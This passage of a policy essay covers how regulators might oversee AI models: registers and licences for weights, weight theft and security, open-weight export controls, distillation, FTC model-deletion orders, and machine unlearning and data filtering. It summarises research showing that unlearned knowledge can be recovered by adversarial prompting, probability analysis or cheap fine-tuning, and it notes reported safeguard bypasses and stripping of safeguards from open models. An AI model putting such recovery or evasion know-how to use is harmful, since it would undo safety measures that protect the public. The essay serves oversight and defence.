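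A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The most developed scheme for supervising models therefore does not currently cover the kind that writes software and plans experiments. According to the consultancy KPMG (2026), the regulators expect banks to apply their general risk controls to such systems and plan to request information about them.

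Extending it would require deleting the footnote, and reviewers would also have to add capability evaluations for uses that nobody intends. Validation of a mortgage model checks whether it does its one task well. The published-papers model could pass such a check by giving chemists excellent advice, and the reviewers would still not know whether it could help a poisoner.

### A licence to hold

Banks supervise models because they use them, but the American rules on dangerous pathogens, which Congress extended after the 2001 anthrax letters, apply to possession itself. A laboratory that keeps a vial of a listed agent in a freezer for ten years has to stay registered the whole time, even if nobody uses the agent.

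According to McKernon and colleagues, the laboratory must name a responsible contact and disclose which agents it will handle, who has access to them, and its safety and security measures. Officials inspect the site and check the backgrounds of key staff. The laboratory also needs approval before it transfers an agent to another laboratory, and must report a theft or loss immediately.

A similar licence for weights would cover the period that existing data-use rules miss. The Dublin company would need it from the end of training until it had destroyed its last copy, including any years after it stopped selling the model. The regulator would know which employees could copy the weights, and the company would need its approval before transferring them.

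Pathogens are easier to license than model weights, because the government can list them by name and vials cannot be sent over the internet. Even so, in 2014 government scientists clearing out a storage room in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s. Weights are easier to forget, since an ordinary backup system may copy the file without anyone deciding to keep it. It would be absurd to license every set of weights on every laptop, so a licensing authority would also have to choose which models to cover, either by testing each one or by using a rough substitute such as training compute.

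### Keeping the weights in one place

A licence is of little use if thieves can take the model's weights. In a 2024 report, RAND, an American research institute, identified 38 ways to steal weights and described five levels of security. The lowest level should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand most operations by the most capable states. Developers can limit how many employees may read the weights, restrict how quickly data can leave the machines that store them, and keep those machines off ordinary networks. The stricter measures also slow the developer's own research.

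Sharing the file with only selected people is risky too. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted a download link on a public message board.

In April 2026, Anthropic took the safer course of withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic did this without publishing the weights, so it could still withdraw anyone's access. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in June that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

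The restriction gave defenders a head start, but its length depended on a competitor's progress. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China write that by September an American developer had reported that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The committees do not name the developer, which may well compete with Zhipu. NIST separately called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks. If the comparison is right, Anthropic's control of its weights kept this level of skill from the public for about five months.

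### Retired models are usually kept

Developers normally keep a model's weights after they stop offering it. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025. After users protested, it restored the model for paying customers within days, which it could do only because it still had the weights.

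There are good reasons to keep retired models: an investigator may need the exact model that caused an incident, and researchers may want to repeat an old test with a better method. But an old copy can be stolen, and it receives less attention than the models that earn money. A register should therefore record separately whether anyone can use a model and whether its weights still exist.

The EU-hosted training text *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* advises engineers to plan a system's retirement when they first design it. Before switching the system off, they should list every service that depends on it, tell the people affected, and write a report giving the reason, the date and the person responsible. That report would make a good last entry in a register, provided it also listed the surviving copies of the model. The advice is for organisations that run their own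 systems, and it assumes they know who else has the model.

### Models that companies download and rename

Developers of open-weight models usually do not know what happens to their models after release. The House Homeland Security Committee spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models, and requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committee compares the models to Huawei network equipment, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. It argues that an inspector can find a radio on a mast, but a company can download a model once, alter it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

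A register that collected information only from developers would have missed how Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese AI models. Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of them helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither company has paid a Chinese developer or has a contract with one, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely people use these models. Congress learned of these uses by asking the companies that run the models.

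The evidence that removal would be slow is weaker. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the committees' warning that it could take several years and cost taxpayers billions. DoorDash estimated that removing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months. Both chairmen are Republicans who want to reduce American dependence on China. Running a model on American servers, as Airbnb does, greatly reduces the risk that customers' data will reach Beijing. The committee also says that anyone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model, which matters more for overseeing capabilities. Even if companies report their use of the model honestly, an overseer won't learn from those reports about criminals who downloaded the same file.

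### The dispute over restricting open weights

Since nobody can recall published weights, some officials have considered stopping their publication or use. In July 2026 the Trump administration was reported to be reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Four days later 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter against "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. By August the letter had 235 signatories, including OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

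The signatories argue that open weights increase competition and let customers control their own data. They add that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can be breached by thieves and can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. The point about detection has some force here. Outside researchers could measure how much of each book Llama 3.1 had memorised because they had its weights, while METR needed Anthropic's permission to see much of its evidence.

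Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei, its chief executive, said he opposed a ban on open-weight models but rejected the claim that they necessarily make AI safer. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone make a dangerous virus while a defence takes years to develop. In its statement, Anthropic asks for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

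Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, thinks these policies would hold back open models almost as effectively as a ban. Developers of closed models would certainly gain if the government restricted free competitors, as Axios also notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). But a test before publication could still be worthwhile, whatever their motive. If it applied equally to open and closed models, it would give the developer of an open model a last chance to act on the result. It is harder to decide what should happen if the model fails.

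In the United States, a rule against publication might also conflict with the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but still recommends building speech protections into any licensing scheme.

### Export controls, first on weights and then on access

The US government has already tried to control the export of model weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created classification 4E091 for the weights of the most powerful closed models. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to many countries. The rule exempted open-weight models. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that no one can practically contain weights once they are published worldwide.

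The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally remove the classification until 19 November 2026, in a regulation that concentrates on hardware. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips for a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. This may limit who can train the next powerful model, but it does nothing about weights that already exist.

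Between those two dates, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two Anthropic models. Officials had heard from an Amazon researcher of a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released to the public. On 12 June 2026 the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Two weeks later the department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again.

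The order's legal basis was doubtful. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it, but only if there is an actual "release" of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights, and that the Commerce Department decided in 2016 that potential access is not a release. The department might reply that a user could distil the model from its answers. The essay compares this with ordinary software, where a programmer can laboriously reconstruct source code from the version a computer runs. Under the rules, giving a foreigner that version does not count as exporting the source code.

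Whether or not it was legal, the order worked within a day because one company held the weights. The same letter sent to Zhipu or Meta about a published model would not have affected people who had already downloaded it. Khawam therefore looks for other points where export controls can still work.

### Distillation leaves no copy to find

An overseer can recognize a stolen weights file by matching it to the fingerprint in the register, provided the copy is unaltered, but this check will not detect a model distilled from the original, because the new model has its own weights.

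The House Homeland Security Committee writes that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where requests come from, to collect American models' outputs on a large scale. In June 2026 Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had carried out the largest such campaign against it so far. A developer can search its records for suspicious patterns of questions, but those records do not show which model someone later trained on the answers.

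Masnick objects to calling this theft. He regards distillation as a way of learning from others' results, much like the training on books and websites that made the American models possible, and he expects distilled models to remain weaker and some way behind. The signatories of the open letter, which Microsoft published, want to keep the technique legal but accept that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern. Without settling this argument, whoever keeps a register could ask every developer to name the models whose outputs it trained on, as they would for any other training data. Honest developers would answer, but a company that had used fraudulent accounts would have good reason not to. If it didn't, an overseer would have to test the new model without knowing which models it had learned from.

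### An entry for the published-papers model

McKernon and colleagues suggest a general threshold of 10²⁶ operations, far above the Dublin company's 1.7 × 10²³. But they would lower it to 10²³ for models trained mainly on data about certain dangerous subjects, including biological sequences and the effects of chemicals on people, and for models shown to make weapons in those fields easier to develop. The published-papers model could therefore qualify, depending on which papers the company used or what tests showed. Its entry in the first autumn might look like this, with the fields on copies and access borrowed from pathogen licences and the review date from banks.

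| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Holder | The Dublin company, with a named officer and an emergency contact |
| Version | 1.0, with the fingerprint of the weights file |
| Source models | None, either fine-tuned or distilled |
| Training | 70 billion weights, 400 billion tokens, 1.7 × 10²³ operations |
| Data | Published scientific papers, lawfully obtained and since deleted |
| Capability evaluations | Skill at planning experiments and benefit to beginners in a laboratory, with the date, tools and elicitation used |
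| Copies | One on the company's servers and one offline backup |
| Access | Customers can send queries; six named employees can reach the weights |
| Status | On sale |
| Next review | Before any change to the weights, tools or use, and otherwise within a year |

If the company deletes the papers, it only has to correct the entry. Suppose the company fine-tunes the model in the second year on 10 billion tokens of laboratory notes, which adds 2.5% to the training data and about the same to the compute. Under the 20% rule, the company would report only the new version's name, unless a capability evaluation showed a large enough gain. But even a small amount of fine-tuning data can change a model's behaviour considerably, so the company should have to run that evaluation every time it fine-tunes the model.

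Connecting the model to a search engine and a laboratory's records doesn't change its number of weights, compute or training data, even though a customer may now use it differently. So the banks' practice of reconsidering a model before a new use is better in this case than any measure of size. The company could test the model once with each common type of tool and ask customers to report unusual tools. It should also test again if researchers publish a much better elicitation method.

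Selling the weights to another company would require prior approval, as transferring a pathogen does, and the buyer would need its own entry. If the company distils a smaller successor, that model should have its own tests and a separate entry that names its source. If the weights are stolen, the company should report the theft immediately, and reviewers should assume that the thief can remove every safeguard. When the company stops selling the model after five years, the model's status changes to retired, but its entry stays open until someone has destroyed both copies.

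Publishing a model's weights should require the most demanding review, which tests the model with its safeguards removed and the best available tools attached. The review has to happen before publication, because afterwards the company could no longer keep a record of the model's copies.

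## Can a capability be removed, or a model ordered destroyed?

If a test in the third year showed that the published-papers model could help a poisoner, an overseer might want the Dublin company to destroy the model or remove only that skill. Since 2019, American regulators have ordered companies to destroy models, mostly because of how the companies obtained or kept their data. Researchers have also developed ways to remove particular knowledge from a model, but several of these remove less than the standard tests indicate.

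### From Cambridge Analytica to OkCupid

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, first ordered model deletion in its case against Cambridge Analytica. The company had collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users, telling them it took no identifying information, and had used the data to train algorithms for targeting political advertisements. In November 2019 the FTC ordered it to destroy the data and any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", derived in whole or in part from the data. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces similar wording through the FTC's later orders.

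In 2021 the FTC applied this remedy to Everalbum, a photo storage company that had let users believe it deleted their photos when they closed their accounts. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Sharpens Focus on Biometrics with Facial Recognition Settlement*, Everalbum had to delete those photos, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' express consent, and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Orders followed against WW (formerly Weight Watchers) over children's data, the camera maker Ring over customers' private videos, and the school software company Edmodo. The most recent orders Wilf-Townsend lists, from January 2025, concern Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics, which traded in location data.

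The FTC has not used the remedy every time it could have. In 2023 it charged Amazon with keeping recordings of children's voices from its Alexa devices and using them to improve its voice recognition. The order stopped Amazon from training future models on recordings it was supposed to delete, but let it keep the models it had already trained.

The OkCupid settlement of March 2026 was weaker still. In 2014 the dating site gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, without the users' consent. The settlement prohibits OkCupid and its owner, Match Group, from misrepresenting how they handle data (OECD, *OkCupid Settles FTC Case Over Unauthorized Sharing of User Photos*, 2026), but it does not require Clarifai to delete anything (Riverfront Times, *Your 2014 OkCupid Profile Might Be Powering Facial Recognition Tech*).

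Clarifai deleted the photos anyway, after having them for twelve years, and said it had also deleted the models trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* notes that the FTC had not accused the company of wrongdoing. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified the deletion of the photos to the FTC, but mentions the deletion of the models only as something the company told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress.

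Companies have agreed to these orders in settlements without challenging the FTC's authority to issue them. When Wilf-Townsend wrote, no court had ruled on model deletion. Texas had asked for deletion in a lawsuit against Meta over biometric data, and *The New York Times* had asked a court to destroy the OpenAI models that incorporate its articles. The newspaper relies on a section of the Copyright Act that lets courts order the destruction of objects that can be used to make unlawful copies.

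### Why destroy the model as well as the data?

One theory is that a model keeps traces of its training data, which law professor Tiffany Li calls an "algorithmic shadow", and that these traces would remain if only the dataset were deleted. Someone might also use the model to infer things about people who were never in the dataset.

Belkadi and Jasserand (2023), in *From Algorithmic Destruction to Algorithmic Imprint*, doubt that this explains the FTC's orders. The agency never gave traces as its reason for ordering deletion, and the scholars who read the orders that way did not rely on any experiment that could show what a model contained. Belkadi and Jasserand see a closer parallel in the "fruit of the poisonous tree", the American doctrine under which courts exclude evidence police found through an illegal search. On that view, the model is tainted even if it reveals nothing about anyone.

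FTC officials have described deleting models mainly as a way to take away profit. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, wrote that the agency was making Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception". The remedy is also called algorithmic disgorgement, because in ordinary disgorgement a wrongdoer gives up what he gained. Officials also hoped to deter other companies. A company that expects to keep its model may treat a fine as a cost of doing business. When the FTC fined Google in 2019 for collecting children's data on YouTube, Chopra dissented, partly because the company would keep an algorithm that the data had made more valuable.

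Deletion also has practical advantages for an agency, which does not have to put a price on a loss of privacy or work out how large a fine would deter a very large company. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that the FTC could not use one of its main powers to recover money for past violations. Wilf-Townsend thinks model deletion survives that ruling because it is an order about future conduct.

The profit theory fits the orders better than the theory of traces, since the orders apply whether or not anyone can extract personal data from the model. But the orders have a weakness under the profit theory, because courts limit disgorgement to the profit that the wrong produced, and an order to delete any model trained "in whole or in part" on unlawful data has no such limit.

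### One blog post and a $78 million model

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule. He points out that it would allow OpenAI's language models to be destroyed if the company had unlawfully used a single 500-word blog post in training them.

His figures for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, show how disproportionate this could be. OpenAI reportedly trained it on 13 trillion tokens, at an estimated cost of $78 million. A 500-word post is about 670 tokens, or one 20-billionth of the training data. If every token contributed equally, the post's share of the training cost would be less than half a cent. The complete works of Shakespeare would account for about 0.000009% of the data, or $7 of the cost. Yet under the "no bad bytes" rule, either would be enough to have the whole model destroyed. A blogger's lawyer could then demand a settlement based on OpenAI's potential loss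 rather than the harm to the blogger.

Counting tokens measures value crudely, because some data are worth far more than others. A small set of specialised records used in fine-tuning might account for most of what customers pay for. Wilf-Townsend therefore suggests that a court start by roughly estimating the model's value and how much of it comes from the unlawful data. Most of the value of Cambridge Analytica's algorithms probably came from the Facebook data, so deleting the algorithms was proportionate.

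If the share is small, the court would look at how the company behaved. A developer that knowingly broke the law, or kept breaking it after warnings, would have a weaker claim to keep its model than one that bought a dataset in good faith. The court would then compare the harm of keeping the model with the harm of destroying it, including harm to others who depend on it.

He compares the problem to a new building that extends onto a neighbour's land. Courts prefer to have such a building removed. But if the intrusion is small, removal would be very expensive and its owner did not know about it, they usually let the building stand and make the owner pay for the land. On the same reasoning, OpenAI would pay the blogger and keep the model. The result could change if the post contained the blogger's medical history and nothing could stop the model from revealing it. Before ordering deletion,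 the court should still ask whether a cheaper measure would work, such as a filter on the model's answers.

This test would make deletion rare for large general models but leave it available against a company that built a narrow product from stolen data. Private claimants who win could also let the developer pay to keep its model. A public agency can hardly sell permission to keep benefiting from a violation, so Wilf-Townsend wants agencies to take more care before ordering a useful model destroyed.

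### When the data were lawful

The Dublin company would not meet the first step of that test, because none of its 400 billion training tokens was unlawful. It made no wrongful gain for a court to take away, and punishing it would deter other companies from lawful conduct. If its model has memorised nothing, there are no traces to remove either. European data protection authorities can order a model erased, but likewise only in response to unlawful processing.

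The Rite Aid case comes closest to an exception. In 2024 the FTC charged the pharmacy chain with using a biased facial recognition system that wrongly identified customers as criminals. Its order covered the photos and videos of customers used in the system and any models derived from them. The complaint was about what the system did to people in shops, not only how the chain had obtained its data. But the agency acted after the system had misidentified customers, and there may be no unfair practice to charge if nobody has yet misused a model's skill.

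A legislature could instead authorise deletion because a model is dangerous. That would raise a different proportionality problem, because destroying the weights to remove one skill would destroy all the others, and most of the published-papers model's value lies in helping chemists with harmless work.

The order also would not reach everyone who has the model, because a court order normally binds only the parties to a case. In Wilf-Townsend's example, an order for Meta to delete Llama would not affect the millions of copies that other people hold. The FTC's phrase "in whole or in part" might be broad enough to cover a model distilled from the original, because the distilled model learned indirectly from the same data. An order based on capability would need similar wording, and someone would have to find the distilled model first.

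### Training again without the material

If destroying the whole model is excessive, the company could train a new one without the material that taught the dangerous skill. Retraining is the most reliable way to remove the influence of particular documents, because the new model is not trained on them.

The cost of retraining a model depends on its size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) prices its experiments at $4 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip running at 34% of capacity. At that rate, the 1.7 × 10²³ operations needed to train the published-papers model would cost about $560,000. Training a model at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $330 million, so its developer would resist retraining it for each newly discovered danger.

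The Dublin company also deleted the papers in the first autumn. It would have to collect them again, and some publishers may have opted out of data mining since. Limits on how long a company may keep its training data can therefore make a model harder to repair.

The company would also have to decide which papers to leave out. That is easy if it wants to remove a particular article, but the model may have learned to plan experiments from most of the library. If the company left out only the papers on poisons, the model might still infer some of their contents from the rest, as the model in the hidden-city experiment identified Paris.

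### Forgotten or only hidden

Machine unlearning is meant to achieve much the same result without the cost of retraining. The simplest method reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less probable. This can damage the model's other abilities, so newer methods are designed to limit this damage. Some compare the model with a reference copy as they push it away from the unwanted answers. Others reward it for giving a plausible alternative, or disrupt the internal signals that the unwanted material produces while keeping other signals steady. Another group of methods leaves the weights unchanged and adds something to each prompt to steer the model away from the subject.

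*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods of making a model forget what it has learned, four that fine-tune the model and two that work through prompts. The researchers presented the study in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, a November 2026 post on Microsoft Research's website. They first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. Nobody had written about these authors before, so the researchers knew exactly what the model had learned and where it had learned it. They then used each method to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

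The standard test for this task measures how closely the model's behaviour resembles that of a model that never saw the forgotten authors. A score near 1 means a close match. Three of the fine-tuning methods scored between 0.919 and 0.999, and the fourth, RMU, scored between 0.466 and 0.765. The prompt-based methods did much worse as the number of authors grew, and scored no more than 0.006 when the model had to forget 20 of them.

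Gupta and colleagues then attacked the four fine-tuned models. Another language model wrote questions designed to recover the missing facts and revised them when they failed. On average, the attacks succeeded between 72.8% and 84.3% of the time, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% against the original model, which had forgotten nothing. One method had scored 0.999 on the standard test, yet attacks on it succeeded 74.7% of the time. Translating the questions into other languages recovered very little, so the standard test was accurate for ordinary questions but did not measure what a determined person could get out of the model.

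The exact rates are less certain than the gap between the two tests. The attacks used only 40 questions about two authors, and an automated judge assessed whether each answer revealed the fact. A person who checked ten of its decisions agreed with seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a plausible but wrong answer as a success. Some correct answers may also have been guesses, such as the paper's example that an author named Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. Running the same attacks on a model never trained on these authors would show how much of the 72.8% comes from guesses and mistakes by the judge.

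Birthplaces and book titles are retained content, which is easier to define than a skill. Anthropic has tested something closer to a capability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report. Its researchers examined 23 models that had undergone unlearning to remove knowledge useful for hacking. On a test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions with four options each, some of the models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The researchers then measured the probability each model assigned to the full text of each answer. Fourteen of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning. The researchers concluded that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

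A model that can answer such questions may still be unable to break into a computer. But the result shows that a model can fail a test without having lost what the test was meant to measure. An overseer who saw only the scores near 25% would have approved some of those models.

An earlier experiment by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, which 凤凰网 also describes, is harder to explain away. They took models that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. They then tested the models on the rest, which nobody could deduce from the facts used in retraining. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Since the retraining had not included the answers, most of them must still have been in the weights.

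*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports that a model can use related knowledge to infer a fact that unlearning appeared to erase, even when it is not very confident of that knowledge. If a model had learned a skill from thousands of papers, removing individual facts would leave a great deal of related knowledge.

Hiding a capability can still be useful while a company controls the weights. If the Dublin company's customers can only send queries, unlearning adds an obstacle on top of its filters, and the company can watch for people trying to get around it. But someone who has downloaded the weights can retrain them in private.

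### Filtering the data before training

A developer that knows which skills it wants a model to lack can remove the relevant material from the data before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested in *Deep Ignorance* whether this produces a more lasting result. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some using the full dataset and others using a version with text related to biological threats removed.

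O'Brien and colleagues' filter flagged each document that had at least two matches with a list of words. In one version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and returned the ones it judged harmless to the dataset. The strictest version discarded everything flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. The filtering needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models did badly on questions about the removed subject, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

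They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biological text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best existing methods applied after training. This difference is further evidence that those methods mostly hide knowledge, because a model needs much more training to learn a subject from the beginning than to recover access to it.

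But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of what the models originally trained on. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering would cost less than $100 in computing time for someone who already had suitable text and knew how to fine-tune a model. Filtering also did not stop the models from using dangerous information in the prompt. A method that disrupts a model's internal signals helped against this, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

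### What filtering did to protein models

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported on whether filtering works for specialised biological models. These models matter because their developers usually publish the weights, and a model that has learned the patterns in viral proteins could help someone design a more dangerous virus. The models they studied had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters and learned to fill in hidden parts of a protein's sequence. They trained some on the full dataset and others on versions without particular groups of viral proteins. The broadest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives, which together made up 4.8% of the entries.

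The filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at predicting viral sequences and almost exactly as good at predicting others. The effect was clearer in larger models. On a test of how mutations change a protein, Maiwald and colleagues compared how much models improved as they grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Models trained without viral proteins gained only 36% as much as unfiltered models on viral proteins, but 99% as much on the rest.

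The loss varied across virus families. At the largest model size, most of it came from retroviruses, the family on which the unfiltered models performed best, and performance on the mutation test hardly changed for some other families. An overseer worried about a particular virus would need the result for that virus rather than the average. The researchers also trained only one model for each combination of size and dataset, so the differences between sizes are somewhat uncertain.

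The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. Performance on viral proteins returned almost completely, with a slight loss elsewhere. For the largest model, this took at most 24 × 10¹⁸ operations and cost between $47 and $79. That is no more than about 0.4% of the computing power used to train the model originally, by a rule-of-thumb count of operations. Recovery became more expensive as the models grew, so it might be a serious obstacle for a much larger model, but nobody has shown that yet.

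The cost does not include finding the sequences, which are mostly public. Maiwald and colleagues measured skill at predicting proteins and did not estimate how much harm anyone could do with it. They conclude that filtering suppresses a capability selectively but is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that governments may also need to control access to the models or to the data that could restore the skill. In their experiments, models generally became good at predicting a virus family's proteins only after training on data from that family, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict a small amount of dangerous data.

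A related approach is to keep the material in the training data but confine what the model learns from it to a small part of the weights. The developer can remove that part before releasing the model publicly and give the complete version only to users it trusts, such as a vaccine laboratory that needs the removed capability.

### A data rule that limits a skill

Filtering limits what a model can do by changing what goes into it, so rules on ingestion and rules on capability partly overlap. Under a data-use rule, a developer excludes a paper because its publisher has opted out or because it contains a patient's details, whereas a capability filter excludes a paper because of what the model would learn from it, even if the developer could lawfully use it. Developers make both decisions at the same stage, and a regulator could ask for records of both in the same file.

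Filtering works best when the material that teaches the unwanted skill is easy to tell apart from the rest. A database records whether a protein comes from a virus, but no such label separates papers that teach a model to plan dangerous experiments from those that teach it to plan useful ones. The Dublin company could leave out papers on nerve agents and accept a model that knows less about them, but it could not filter out skill at planning experiments without losing its product.

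The developer would also have to decide before training whether to filter the data. If it waits for a bad test result before considering filters, it will miss the chance to use them cheaply. By the third year, filtering the data means training the model again, at a cost of about $560,000 plus the work of rebuilding the library.

### Proof that a capability is gone

Regulators have no accepted test that could establish whether a capability has been removed from a model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, finds no standard evaluation that reliably distinguishes forgetting from a change in behaviour. No standard benchmark includes attackers who have the weights and adapt to the method the developer used. A regulator would therefore have to ask for several kinds of evidence.

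Suppose the Dublin company says it has removed its model's ability to help make a certain class of poison. It should define the ability and show how well the model did before the change, using tests that try hard to elicit it. It should also show how well the model now does on ordinary chemistry, since a model that had become bad at everything would also seem to have lost this ability.

The regulator would then need independent testers with access to the weights. They should vary the form of their questions and look at the probabilities the model gives to possible answers, because Anthropic's researchers found knowledge that way after multiple-choice scores had fallen. They should know which removal method the company used and try to defeat it. They should also give the model a search engine and relevant documents, since models could still use outside information after filtering.

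The most informative test would be to retrain the model on part of the removed material and examine it on the rest, as Deeb and Roger did. The testers should do the same with a similar model that never learned the material. If the Dublin company's model recovers much faster, or answers questions outside the new training that the comparison model cannot, it has kept some of what was removed. Training the comparison model is expensive. At frontier scale, a developer might be able to afford only a smaller pair of models, and the protein results show that the effect of leaving material out can change with size.

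Even if a test shows that one file lacks the capability, the company would still have it if it kept the original weights in its offline backup. The regulator would therefore need a list of every copy, every fine-tuned version and every model distilled from the original, with proof of what happened to each. An inspector can confirm that a file has gone from a server but cannot prove that no other copy exists. The company's records of who had access to the weights would help, as would a sworn statement from a named officer, with a penalty for lying. The public has not seen this much evidence about Clarifai's models.

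Even then, the regulator would have to ask how easily someone could teach the model the skill again. The filtered protein models had never learned about viral proteins, so they would pass any fair test of whether the knowledge was gone, but anyone with the weights and the public sequences could still teach it to them for about $80. Before a developer publishes a model's weights, the regulator should therefore require an estimate of the cost of restoring the skill. If the weights stay on the company's servers, the regulator also needs to know who can fine-tune the model and whether the company checks their data.

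## Should oversight attach to the model, the company or the use?

No regulator could gather that much evidence about every model, so a law needs a trigger, a fact that makes its duties apply to someone. The trigger may be a feature of the model, such as its training compute or test score, or it may be the size of the company, the setting in which people use the model, or the content of the training data. The model trained on published papers is hard to cover with most of these triggers, because the model and its company are small and it has harmed nobody.

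### How fast a compute threshold goes out of date

A compute threshold is based on the assumption that more training operations make a more capable model. Epoch AI thinks this was reasonable when the EU drafted the AI Act. At that time, pre-training, the phase in which a language model learns to predict text, took 90% to 99% of the operations, and larger runs consistently produced better models. Developers now rely much more on distillation, on training data that other models generate, and on further training in reasoning.

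They also get more out of each operation. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability after *t* years is

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{6^t}$$

where *C*₀ is the compute needed at the start. A result that took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁶/36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, two years later. That is below the EU's line of 10²⁵, which the falling requirement would cross after about 15 months. After roughly three and a half years, a developer would need only 1.7 × 10²³ operations, as many as the Dublin company used.

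The sixfold figure is an estimate of general progress and may be wrong for a particular skill. But even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, the fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would take just over two years.

Anthropic's models show how much a compute threshold can miss. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. These include some that advanced the frontier, and many used far fewer operations, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous backslashN says that the count includes training after pre-training, and worries that the disclosure undermines plans for international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters. A reply there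 points out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone would miss some capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Outsiders cannot check that belief, since large developers usually keep their compute figures secret.

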